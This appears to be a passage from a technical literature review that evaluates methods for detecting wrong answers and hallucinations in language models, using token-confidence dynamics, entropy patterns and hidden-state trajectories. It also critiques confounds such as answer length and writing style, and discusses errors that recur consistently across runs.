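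### Long runs look unstable

The 128-token limit is a separate reason to doubt the GSM8K results, because truncation alone could produce a correlation between high peaks and wrong answers. The grader takes the last number in the output as the answer, so if the limit cuts a solution short, it marks an intermediate number wrong. Truncated runs are also the longest, so they have the most chances to reach a high peak.

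Chen and colleagues don't report how many runs hit the limit, but their accuracy figures are odd. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 12% of the first 300 problems, yet 43% of the full set of 1,319, which includes those 300. If the settings were the same, it must have solved about 53% of the rest. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 50% of the full set, while a Llama model less than half its size solved 71%. Truncation would explain both results, but differences in formatting might too. The scores from the first 50 tokens are safer evidence, because most runs have the same number of chances to show instability. Truncation could still affect them, since an unstable opening may itself lead to a longer solution, which is more likely to hit the limit.

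Run length has proved a serious problem for a related method, DeepConf, which averages a model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each run by its lowest window average. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 runs for each of 500 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and compared right and wrong runs only within the same problem so that differences in difficulty between problems couldn't produce the result.

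| What ranks the runs | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest run first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

DeepConf's score carried no detectable information beyond length. Mallappa attributed this to slow drifts in confidence, which give a longer run more time to reach a low point. The effect appears even within a single run, where the final answer is fixed. When she extended the stretch she examined from the first 2,048 tokens to the first 6,144, the lowest average confidence on MATH500 fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 when she shuffled the tokens, which destroys the drift. Confidence fluctuated slightly more from token to token in wrong runs, but after controlling for length, this fluctuation predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. The MATH500 figures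 come from just 31 problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and larger models may behave differently.

The same issue makes one of the best results in this literature harder to interpret. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts "bursts", in which entropy rises by more than a set amount over a short window, and "rebounds", in which it exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a set amount. Its score is the average of the two counts multiplied by one plus the variance of the entropy. Over 26,356 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, this score had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for average entropy.

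But most tokens have almost no entropy, so the lowest earlier value soon drops to nearly zero, and after that every sufficiently uncertain token counts as a rebound. This makes the score close to a count of uncertain tokens, and Zhu and colleagues don't divide it by length, so longer answers can score higher. They also pooled school problems with competition problems, and low temperatures with high ones. A different test controls for difficulty by having the model answer each problem 16 times. Using the score to weight the votes gave 60.6% accuracy, against 46.2% for a simple majority. That is a large gain, but wrong answers to a given problem may also be longer, so the test doesn't show whether the shape of the entropy curve matters.

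Even plain signs of hesitation can be proxies for length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 when the effect of length was removed. *U-Space* (2026) kept the question and answer fixed and padded the reasoning with filler such as "1, 2, 3". Averaged confidence scores drifted towards the value typical of the padding, although the padding gave the model no information that should change its certainty.

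A defender of instability measures can reply that controlling for length removes too much. A model may write more because it is uncertain, which would make length partly an effect of instability. *PEAR* (2025) finds that entropy and length rise together across reasoning models, which is consistent with this. The argument preserves the idea that uncertainty leads to error, but there is little reason to compute a complicated score when counting tokens predicts errors just as well.

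### How confidence changes over a run

In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) looked at the whole run, not only its worst moment. They divided each answer into steps, averaged the token probabilities within each step, and searched for rules that separate right answers from wrong ones, such as confidence staying above some level between two given steps. The rules that marked wrong answers were similar across four sets of questions, while those that marked right answers varied much more. This fits the idea that failing runs have something in common, but the signal is weak, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.62 in the one test for which they report it.

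The end of a run seems to be the most informative part. Liu and colleagues gave their network 64 tokens at a time, and its judgements were generally more accurate for windows near the end. *ERR+* (2026) describes a sustained fall in entropy in correct runs after an exploratory phase, and persistently high entropy in wrong ones. *From Stories to Features* (2026) finds that hidden states show a similar late shift towards confidence. A signal this late can help choose among finished answers, but stopping a bad run when it appears would save little computation. Even when used to choose among answers, Liu and colleagues' score helped only slightly. Weighting votes by it across 128 runs per question raised accuracy on GSM8K from 93.3% to 94.1%.

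*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) casts doubt on what the late signal means. The researchers interrupted runs at several points, told the model to conclude, and sampled eight final answers each time. Disagreement among those answers fell in nearly the same way whether the original run ended right or wrong, and was low by the end in both cases. A model can apparently settle on a wrong answer while its token probabilities are still spread across different ways of wording the reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, could predict from hidden states, after only a few tokens, whether a run would end correctly. So the outcome may already be likely long before token confidence reflects it.

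### From wrong answers to hallucinations

Chen and colleagues' signal predicts wrong final answers, and they state that it is not a hallucination detector. An arithmetic slip may have a different cause from an invented fact. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) tests hallucination more directly, using a benchmark of labelled examples from chat, summaries, question answering and reasoning. It feeds the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at each step, along with a few derived measures, into a small neural network that reads them in order. The network reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for length alone, so length explains much less here than it does in mathematics.

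The order of the token probabilities also appears to matter. On F1, a measure that accounts for both missed hallucinations and false alarms, networks given the full sequence scored between 0.55 and 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the best model given only summary statistics. But a trained network can use any pattern in the probabilities, including patterns unrelated to instability. A simpler measure, how much the model's uncertainty between the chosen token and its main alternative changes on average, is closer to Chen and colleagues' idea. It had an AUROC of 0.657 on one set of hallucinations and 0.509 on another.

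Most of the text in these tests also came from other models. Shapiro and colleagues had a Llama model assign a probability to each token, which measures how likely the text is under Llama, not how stable Llama's probabilities are when it generates text. When Llama generated the answers itself, the network's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, but 0.65 on both CoQA and HotpotQA and 0.59 on a set of news summaries. The patterns the network learned were also specific to Llama. When it was applied to a Qwen model's probabilities, its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely above the 0.51 expected from weighted random guessing.

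## The case that hidden-state dynamics predict hallucination

Token probabilities leave out much of what a model computes, and some of what its hidden states encode may never appear in the text. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare this to a student in an exam who senses "I don't know this" but writes an answer anyway. If hidden states contain a similar sign of doubt, a detector could find it in a single run, whereas INSIDE needs ten samples so that it can compare hidden states between runs.

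Many researchers look for signs of hallucination in how hidden states change, either from layer to layer for a single token or from token to token at a fixed layer. Jaca and colleagues track both kinds of change. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses the same distinction to compare correct and incorrect runs.

The distinction between paths across tokens and paths across layers matters because a path across tokens grows with the answer, so answer length can distort the result, while every token passes through the same number of layers. Large changes between layers are also normal, because each layer applies its own weights and the layers would have no effect if the state never changed.

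### Change across layers

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) first converted the hidden states at intermediate layers into words. Familiar names and common phrases tended to appear in early layers and stay, while less certain words became clear only in deep layers. The states also fluctuated for longer before settling when the model's answer was uncertain.

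The measure doesn't require answers labeled right or wrong. For each token, the method calculates the cosine similarity between the hidden state at every layer and the hidden state at the last layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the curve across layers ends at 1. The method then finds the sharpest bend in the curve, ignoring the first ten layers. The stability score is one minus the variance of the curve before the bend, and the convergence score is the average slope after it. The method averages the two scores for each token and adds up these averages over the answer, giving more weight to tokens that receive more of the model's attention at the end.

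Bu and colleagues tested this method on six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.71 over the 24 combinations, compared with 0.66 for semantic entropy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it took about an hour on two of the question sets, compared with 25 hours for a method based on sampling.

However, the two parts of the score do poorly when used separately:

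| Score | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 0.71 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Stability before the bend | 0.53 | 0.41–0.71 |
| Convergence after the bend | 0.55 | 0.47–0.68 |

The stability score directly tests the idea that hallucinated tokens are unstable in the early layers, and it does little better than guessing. In ten of the 24 combinations, it does worse than guessing.

The convergence score turns out not to measure wavering. An average slope depends only on where a curve starts and ends, and this one always ends at 1. If L is the number of layers, b the layer of the bend and s the similarity there, the score is

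C = (1 − s) / (L − b).

A state that moves back and forth after the bend gets the same score as one that moves directly to its final position. In a model with 32 layers and a bend at layer 22, a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.01, and a similarity of 0.4 gives 0.06. The token with the higher similarity has almost settled but counts as less confident, which is hard to reconcile with the observation that familiar words settle early.

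Two scores that are nearly useless alone can predict errors well together if their irrelevant variation cancels out. Bu and colleagues describe their scores as complementary but don't show that this cancellation happens, so it is unclear why the combined score predicts errors.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, estimate which of two components dominates the update to the hidden state at each layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward network adds knowledge stored in the model's weights. They measure how closely the update points towards the state of each token in the context and turn these measurements into proportions. They then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those proportions and the model's attention to the same tokens. A low divergence suggests that attention drove the update, and a high one suggests that the feed-forward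 network did.

They average this score over the tokens of an answer to get one number per layer, then train a small neural network on labelled answers to recognise hallucinations from those numbers. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. A probe that reads a hidden state directly, without information about how it changed, did worse in 10 of the 12 tests, but the averages were close, at 0.79 for the network and 0.76 for the probe.

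The ICR score is informative, but it doesn't measure instability. It follows a similar pattern across the layers on all four question sets, starting low and peaking between layers 10 and 15. The network learns how hallucinations differ from that pattern, and they can differ from it even when the score changes smoothly from layer to layer.

The measure in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does include abrupt change. If a model had to choose its next token at an intermediate layer, it would rank one token first and several others close behind. Jeong and colleagues find the directions in the hidden state that separate the top token from these alternatives. Within the small space those directions define, they record how far the state moves between layers and how sharply it turns. The space changes with depth, so they rotate the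 spaces of neighbouring layers into alignment before comparing them, and also record how much the space drifts.

A small network trained on these measurements then predicts whether an answer is a hallucination. Five models generated the answers from prompts in HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and ChatGPT labeled the answers.

| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62–0.76 |
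| General requests | 0.65–0.70 |
| Summaries | 0.58–0.63 |
| Dialogue | 0.52–0.58 |

When models hallucinated in question answering, their hidden states often made large steps and sharp turns within a narrow band of layers. When the movement was spread over many layers, hallucinated and correct answers looked alike.

Jeong and colleagues also went back to the token where the burst occurred and generated the rest of the answer again, limiting the size of the step at the layer where the burst had occurred. This is a more direct test of whether an abnormal jump causes the error than Akarlar's activation patching, which replaced a whole state. With a Llama 3 model, the hallucination rate in question answering fell from 15.1% to 7.7%. Across all five models, the relative reduction was 17–49% in question answering but only 2–7% in summaries.

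These reductions overstate the benefit. The researchers applied the limit only to answers already labelled as hallucinations, so the figures leave out any correct answers it would have spoiled. Some wrong answers would also come out right on a second attempt even without the limit.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.96, the highest claimed for a measure across layers. Mir describes the path of a true statement as smooth and that of a hallucination as oscillating. The method compares the hidden state at each layer with what Mir calls a ground-truth embedding, which a separate model computes from the same text that is being tested. The embedding therefore contains no independent information about whether the text is true. Before the comparison, two small networks map the states and the embedding into a shared space. Mir trains these networks on labelled examples to place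 the two close together for true statements and far apart for false ones, so at least part of the separation between true and false statements comes from this training.

### Change across tokens

A falsehood in the middle of a sentence may barely change the hidden state at the last token, which is the only state many earlier probes read. *HD-NDEs* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers that differ only in the middle and have almost the same hidden state at that token.

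Their detector reads the last-layer state of every token in order. It treats these states as points on a continuous curve and learns a differential equation that describes how the curve changes from moment to moment. In the simplest version, the starting point and the equation determine the rest of the curve. A "controlled" version also lets the observed states influence the curve along the way, and a "stochastic" version adds random noise. A final classifier labels the path as that of a true or a false statement. The researchers train the whole system on labelled examples.

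How much the path helps depends on the test. In one, Li, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite true statements into false ones with as few changes as possible. In another, they took existing question sets with several right and wrong answers and chose the pair whose wording differed most. The averages below cover six models and four sets of data in each test:

| Test | Probe of the last token | Controlled equation |
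|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical statements | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Answers with very different wording | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A simple probe can separate true texts from false ones almost as well as a model of the whole path when the two kinds of text look different. The path model's gain over the probe on nearly identical statements is more interesting, because differences in style can explain less of it. The gain persisted when the researchers trained on statements about companies, scientific facts and cities and tested on statements about inventions, where the controlled version scored 0.80 and the simple probe 0.65.

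The rewriting may still have left clues about which statements are false. One example changes "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". If many of the false statements contain a negation, a detector that uses every token can learn to find it more easily than one that uses only the end. The models also read these statements rather than writing them, so the results can't show that a model's states become unstable when it hallucinates.

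Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) use no trained classifier in *D-Score*. They reason that a model processing a claim that conflicts with its knowledge has to represent both the claim and some sign of the conflict, which should spread its hidden states over more directions. To measure this, they put the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer in a matrix and compute its singular values, which give the strength of the variation in each independent direction. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least a set fraction of the largest. For example, if the values are 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and the cutoff is one-fifth of the largest, or 2, the score is 3.

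The D-Score measures how varied the tokens' hidden states are, but not how abruptly they change from one token to the next. It is computed from the singular values of the state matrix, which don't change when the states are reordered. A path that jumps back and forth between distant points therefore scores the same as one that moves through the same points smoothly.

Raimondi and colleagues had three models read texts from two annotated collections. The score's AUROC was 0.63–0.67 on a set of factual errors and 0.57–0.62 on summaries that had to match a source. These figures come from each model's best layer, so a detector with its layer fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The score can't exceed the number of tokens, and Raimondi and colleagues warn that long or complex texts may raise the score even when they are accurate.

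Another of their tests fits the idea of an internal conflict. They asked each model whether the texts contained hallucinations, then dropped the hallucinated texts it had failed to flag. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73. The D-Score seems to work best on errors that the model can recognise when asked.

### Finding the first wrong step

All the detectors above evaluate a whole text. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, try to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. They expect correct reasoning to move through hidden-state space in a regular way and the first error to appear as a sudden departure from that pattern.

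The method averages the states of the tokens in each step into one point. Contrastive principal component analysis then finds the directions in which first errors lie far from correct steps while correct steps vary little. Along those directions, the method measures each step's position, speed and acceleration, and whether it continues in the direction of the previous step. A small network, called the teacher, turns these measurements into a probability of error.

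Alvarez and Baheri prove that this approach can locate the first error if the error causes a large enough departure. Suppose the first error is at step t. The chance of finding exactly that step is at least

1 − α − β − (t − 1)p,

where α is the chance that the measurements are badly off, β is the chance that the error causes no large departure, and p is an upper limit on the chance that a given correct step triggers a false alarm. The guarantee weakens as t grows because each correct step before the error is another opportunity for a false alarm. The proof assumes the point in dispute, since β could be close to 1 for smooth errors. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that no such guarantee is possible for an error whose hidden states look like those of correct reasoning.

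Their teacher outperforms detectors based on entropy, attention and ordinary probes, and it keeps working on new models and datasets. But it needs labels showing which steps are correct even in the example it is judging, because it measures every position from the average of that example's correct steps. Each correct step pulls that average towards itself, which alone makes the correct steps look closer together than they are. If the hidden states were pure noise with a variance of 1 in each direction, and an example had four correct steps, the expected squared distance from their average would be 0.75 per direction for a correct step and 1.25 for a wrong one.

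Hidden states have thousands of directions, so a small gap in each could add up to a clear separation even before the software selects the most useful directions. The same artefact would arise with any model or dataset, which may help explain why the teacher transfers so well. Alvarez and Baheri present the teacher as an upper bound on the available signal rather than a usable detector.

The usable version is a "student" network that learns from the teacher and from labelled steps but needs only hidden states once trained. It beats the other detectors on data like its training data, but its performance drops sharply on unfamiliar data. It has therefore probably learned features of particular datasets as well as any general sign of error.

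### One hidden state may be enough

Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector passes the hidden states from a single intermediate layer to a network trained on answers that GPT-4o had marked right or wrong. It doesn't compare layers, and its simplest version averages the tokens' states or keeps only the last one. It doesn't measure the "representational instability" they say it finds, or the representational inconsistencies its full name refers to.

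On four question sets and three models, this detector reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94 when it could read the answer. It reached 0.71 to 0.87 from the question alone, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. It also transferred fairly well between question sets. When it was trained on one set and tested on another, with one layer fixed in advance, it mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone.

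The question-only version succeeds before any answer exists, so its success can't be explained by the answer's trajectory. Like the probes of Kossen and colleagues, the detector may be picking up features of the question, such as an obscure subject. A network trained on whole trajectories has access to the same information, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that changes between hidden states matter. To test that, researchers would need to compare it with an equally capable network that reads the states without their order.

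### Two forecasters

Wilson and Akrout use prediction most explicitly. They draw on Koopman theory, which describes a complicated system with linear equations by tracking enough quantities derived from its state. Their method works on finished text, so it can test models whose internal states are private.

A separate embedding model converts each token of a text into a vector. The software reduces the vector to its 500 strongest components, here called y, and adds products of some of the components to form a longer vector z. A linear forecaster is a matrix A that turns the z of one token into a prediction for the next:

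predicted z(k+1) = A z(k).

Wilson and Akrout fit one matrix, A_true, to texts labelled true and another, A_false, to hallucinated texts. In each case they choose the matrix that makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Given a new text, they compute the error of both forecasters at every token, counting only the original 500 components:

e_true(k) = ‖ y(k+1) − [A_true z(k)] ‖ and e_false(k) = ‖ y(k+1) − [A_false z(k)] ‖.

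The square brackets mean that the added products are left out, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The score for a text is

S = √(Σ e_false(k)²) − √(Σ e_true(k)²).

A positive score means the forecaster fitted to true texts predicted better. The software labels the text a hallucination if the score falls below a threshold.

For a small example, let each state be a single number and leave out the products. Suppose that the next state is usually 0.8 times the current one in true texts and 0.5 times in hallucinated texts. A new text has the states 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. The true-text forecaster predicts 0.8 and 0.56 for the last two states, so its errors are 0.10 and 0.06, and the root of their summed squares is 0.12. The other forecaster predicts 0.5 and 0.35, so its errors are 0.20 and 0.15, and the root of their summed squares is 0.25. The score is 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13, so with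 a threshold of zero the text is classified as true.

Two other texts show what the score leaves out:

| States | Error of true-text forecaster | Error of false-text forecaster | S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | true |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.34 | 0 | −0.34 | hallucination |
| 1.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 0.38 | true |

One forecaster predicts the text in the middle row perfectly, and the method flags that text. Both forecasters predict the text in the bottom row poorly, but the method passes it with the highest score of the three. The method subtracts one forecaster's dynamics prediction error from the other's, which removes most of the information about how predictable the text was.

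### Nearly perfect on one benchmark

Wilson and Akrout tested the method with five embedding models on three benchmarks. HaluEval supplied pairs of true and false summaries, FELM supplied sentences on subjects such as science and mathematics, and WikiBio supplied the biographies written by GPT-3 on which Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the share of hallucinations caught and the share of true texts accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

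| Embedding model | HaluEval | FELM | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina | 80.1% | 63.5% | 65.2% |
| F2LLM | 84.6% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | 94.2% | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 | 99.3% | 68.4% | 65.6% |

On FELM, the best result was slightly above the 67.1% for GPT-4 acting as a judge, although GPT-4 had a higher F1. On WikiBio, the best embedding model had an area under the precision–recall curve of 85.3, compared with 82.0 for SelfCheckGPT. The 82.0 must come from one of SelfCheckGPT's weaker versions, because the best one scored 93.4 in the original experiments. Wilson and Akrout tested on only 32 of the 238 biographies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show that the embedding models beat the best sampling methods at finding false sentences. On the harder task of finding wholly fabricated sentences, the best embedding model scored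 54.1, about the same as the 53.2 for SelfCheckGPT's best version.

The HaluEval result stands out, and there are good reasons to doubt that it reflects factual accuracy. Whether a summary is faithful depends on the article it summarises, but as Wilson and Akrout describe their method, the embedding model receives only the summary. A false summary can be plausible, so a careful human reader given only the summary couldn't reach 99.3% without some other clue.

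Style could provide that clue. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false summaries on instruction, while the true ones are reference summaries that came with the news articles. A forecaster fitted to the false summaries can learn which kinds of word tend to follow which in ChatGPT's prose, and one fitted to the true summaries can do the same for the reference prose. Comparing the two forecasters would then identify the writer. Wilson and Akrout show that the strongest components of the vectors have similar distributions in true and false texts, so the difference isn't a simple shift in vocabulary. But the forecasters learn the transitions between words, which also reflect a writer's habits.

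With the Jina model, balanced accuracy rose from 80.1% on all summaries to 92.5% on those with at least 150 tokens. Wilson and Akrout see this as a sign that longer trajectories show the dynamics more clearly. But more text would also make it easier to recognise a writer, so the results fit both explanations equally well.

On HaluEval, Jeong and colleagues had models write their own summaries, so that the true and false summaries in each test came from the same model. Their AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.63 are far below the 0.88 to 0.999 that Wilson and Akrout report for the ready-made pairs. The methods and labels also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much style contributes. FELM and WikiBio are closer to ordinary use because their errors weren't written on request, and the forecasters do only moderately well on them.

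### What the forecasters are forecasting

Wilson and Akrout present the embedding vectors as observations of the dynamics of the model that generated the text. The link is indirect, because the same words would produce the same vectors if a person had written them, and any instability in the model that did not affect the wording would not appear in the vectors.

In the Llama 3 version, which has the best HaluEval score, each vector also depends on the tokens that come after it. The state at one token can already contain information about the next token, so predicting the next state is not a forecast in the usual sense. The Mistral version scored 94.2%, so this feature can't explain the whole result.

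Wilson and Akrout report F1 and balanced accuracy at whichever threshold maximises each. This makes the figures too favourable, because a detector in use would need a threshold set in advance. The problem matters little on HaluEval, which has 8,000 test entries and where the AUROC, which needs no threshold, is also high. On FELM, with 100 test entries, a few lucky cases could noticeably raise the best result.

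Wilson and Akrout also applied forecasters fitted to one embedding model's vectors to those of another. Balanced accuracy over the 60 combinations averages 53.3%, with a maximum of 63.0%. They call the better results evidence that hallucination has universal dynamic properties. An average so close to chance (50%) is weak support for that idea, especially since choosing the best threshold can push even a useless score slightly above chance. The poor transfer doesn't count against the original detector, because there is no reason to expect the components of two embedding models to mean the same thing. Wilson and Akrout note that even reordering the components would normally ruin a forecaster.

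### Which methods measure instability

A measure of instability should rise when a model's states change more abruptly or become harder to predict, whatever the text is about, but few of these methods provide such a measure.

| Method | Path | Labelled errors | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | across layers | not needed | early variation, and how far the state is from settled at the bend |
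| Zhang and colleagues | across layers | for training | whether attention or the feed-forward network drives updates |
| Jeong and colleagues | across layers | for training | a learned mix of step sizes, turns and drift |
| Li, Geng and colleagues | across tokens | for training | any learned difference between paths |
| Raimondi and colleagues | across tokens, order ignored | for choosing settings | the number of directions the states occupy |
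| Alvarez and Baheri (student) | across reasoning steps | for training | learned signs of departure from correct steps |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | none | for training | any learned difference between states |
| Wilson and Akrout | across tokens | for fitting | which class of text the path resembles more |

Bu and colleagues' stability score is the only one that measures fluctuation directly and without training, and its average AUROC is 0.53. Jeong and colleagues also measure abrupt movement, but they use a trained network to interpret it, so an unusually small step could also count as a warning. Their AUROCs range from 0.52 to 0.76. The highest-scoring methods can use any difference between true and false examples, including the question's subject and the answer's style.

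This pattern makes the trained detectors' accuracy poor evidence for the theory that hallucination is a breakdown in the model's dynamics. The detectors can still be useful to a developer who has labelled errors from the same model and the same kind of task, and who may not care whether they respond to instability or to something else. The best support for the theory is the experiment in which Jeong and colleagues limited abnormal steps between layers. Limiting these steps had a substantial effect mainly in question answering.

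## The case that many hallucinations are stable

A language model is trained to predict text whether or not it is true, and some of that text contains mistakes. If most of the pages that mention a composer give the wrong year of death, the model will learn that year as firmly as it would have learned the right one. It can then give the wrong year in every run, with high token probabilities. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time for reasons other than mistakes in its training text.

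Better measurement can't solve this problem. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 95% of runs and gives a particular wrong answer in the rest, while on another question the proportions are reversed. The semantic entropy is 0.20 nats in both cases, however many runs a researcher samples. Any score computed only from how much the answers vary will be the same for both questions. A detector can distinguish them only with other information, such as a reference text, a record of the model's past mistakes or a second model.

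### Errors that appear in every run

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Stable errors therefore make up a larger share of errors in larger models, at least within this range.

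The low temperature makes errors look more stable than they would at temperature 1. If a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.2, then 15 samples at temperature 1 will all give the wrong answer about 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples are wrong rises to about 40%. The trend across model sizes is more reliable, because the temperature was the same for every model.

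Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on two collections of answers. All the wrong answers in one were self-consistent errors, and all those in the other were inconsistent errors. These AUROCs are averages over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
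| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hidden-state probes on two models | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from its definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, and no correct answer can score lower, so at best the measure gives both the same score. Token probabilities have a similar limitation, because the model nearly always gives a high probability to an answer it produces 16 times out of 16.

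The probe's result is more informative because the probe reads only the hidden state at the end of an answer. Tan and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from one question set and tested it on the other. It detected self-consistent errors much better than chance, but clearly less well than it detected inconsistent ones, so stable errors also look more like right answers inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a class of hallucinations whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual answers, so standard detectors fail on them.

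A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, then combined a probe on that model's hidden states with the original probe. The last row of the table shows the result. The small overlap also suggests that most stable errors aren't popular misconceptions, since models trained on similar web text should share those.

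### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In the composer example, the model never learned the right year. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked instead for cases where a model confidently gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

To test for knowledge, the researchers asked a model each question six times, once at temperature zero and five times at temperature 0.5, with three worked examples in the prompt. An answer counted as known only if all six attempts matched the reference exactly. They then asked the question again after a short introduction. One introduction imitated a child who needed help with a school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needed to pass. If the model now answered wrongly at temperature zero, it had hallucinated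 despite knowing the answer.

They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token
- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
- semantic entropy.

The threshold for each measure of confidence was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations fell on the confident side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make it more overconfident. About a fifth of hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

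The story about Alice and Bob encourages mistakes, so a model that gives a wrong answer may only be playing Bob. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, addressed this with 56 everyday prompts, such as requests for help and instructions to stick to verifiable facts. Human raters judged prompts of this kind to be neutral. With ten of these prompts, the models got 4–5% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew wrong, and 7–11% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Across all 56 prompts, 9–43% of such errors were confident. Even an instruction to be truthful could cause errors. One model placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when asked plainly, but in the Pacific when told to keep its replies grounded in facts.

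The team also checked whether its test identified knowledge. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for right and wrong answers, then added it to the activations while the model answered. The addition can't supply a fact that the model lacks, so it should mainly help with known questions. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones. The gap supports the test, although most errors of both kinds remained.

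The same confident errors tended to recur under different prompts, which suggests they are not just the random misses that any imperfect threshold produces. On Natural Questions, errors with a high first-token probability overlapped by 26–41% between groups of prompts, compared with 5–14% for random samples of errors.

However, these errors are stable only while the prompt stays the same. The model gives the right answer when the question is asked in a different form, so testing several versions of the question, rather than rerunning one version, could expose the errors. Simhi and colleagues' work is good evidence that sampling a single prompt misses errors, but it isn't evidence that the models have learned falsehoods.

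### Training a model to vary its answers

In a pilot for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer questions from SQuAD ten times each. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical.

That figure could overstate or understate how many errors are stable. An answer with a probability of 0.9 has a 35% chance of appearing in all ten runs, so some of these errors would vary if the model ran more times. But the count leaves out wrong answers that changed in wording between runs and kept the same meaning, and semantic entropy misses those too.

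To remedy this, they train the model to vary its answers more, in the hope that the meaning will change only when the model is unsure. The training doesn't use questions the model finds uncertain. A language model writes several paraphrases of the correct answer to each training question, and a check by a language model discards any set that contains a contradiction. In the first version, the model being trained learns to produce each paraphrase as an answer. In the second, it learns to prefer a response that lists varied paraphrases over one that lists near-copies. The two versions can also be used in sequence.

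If the model has learned an answer well, this training should change only the wording. If several answers are competing and one usually wins, it may let the others appear. The table shows averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets:

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 40% |
| Ordinary training on correct answers | 0.74 | 35% |
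| Varied paraphrases | 0.75 | 39% |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.75 | 41% |
| Paraphrases, then preference | 0.76 | 39% |

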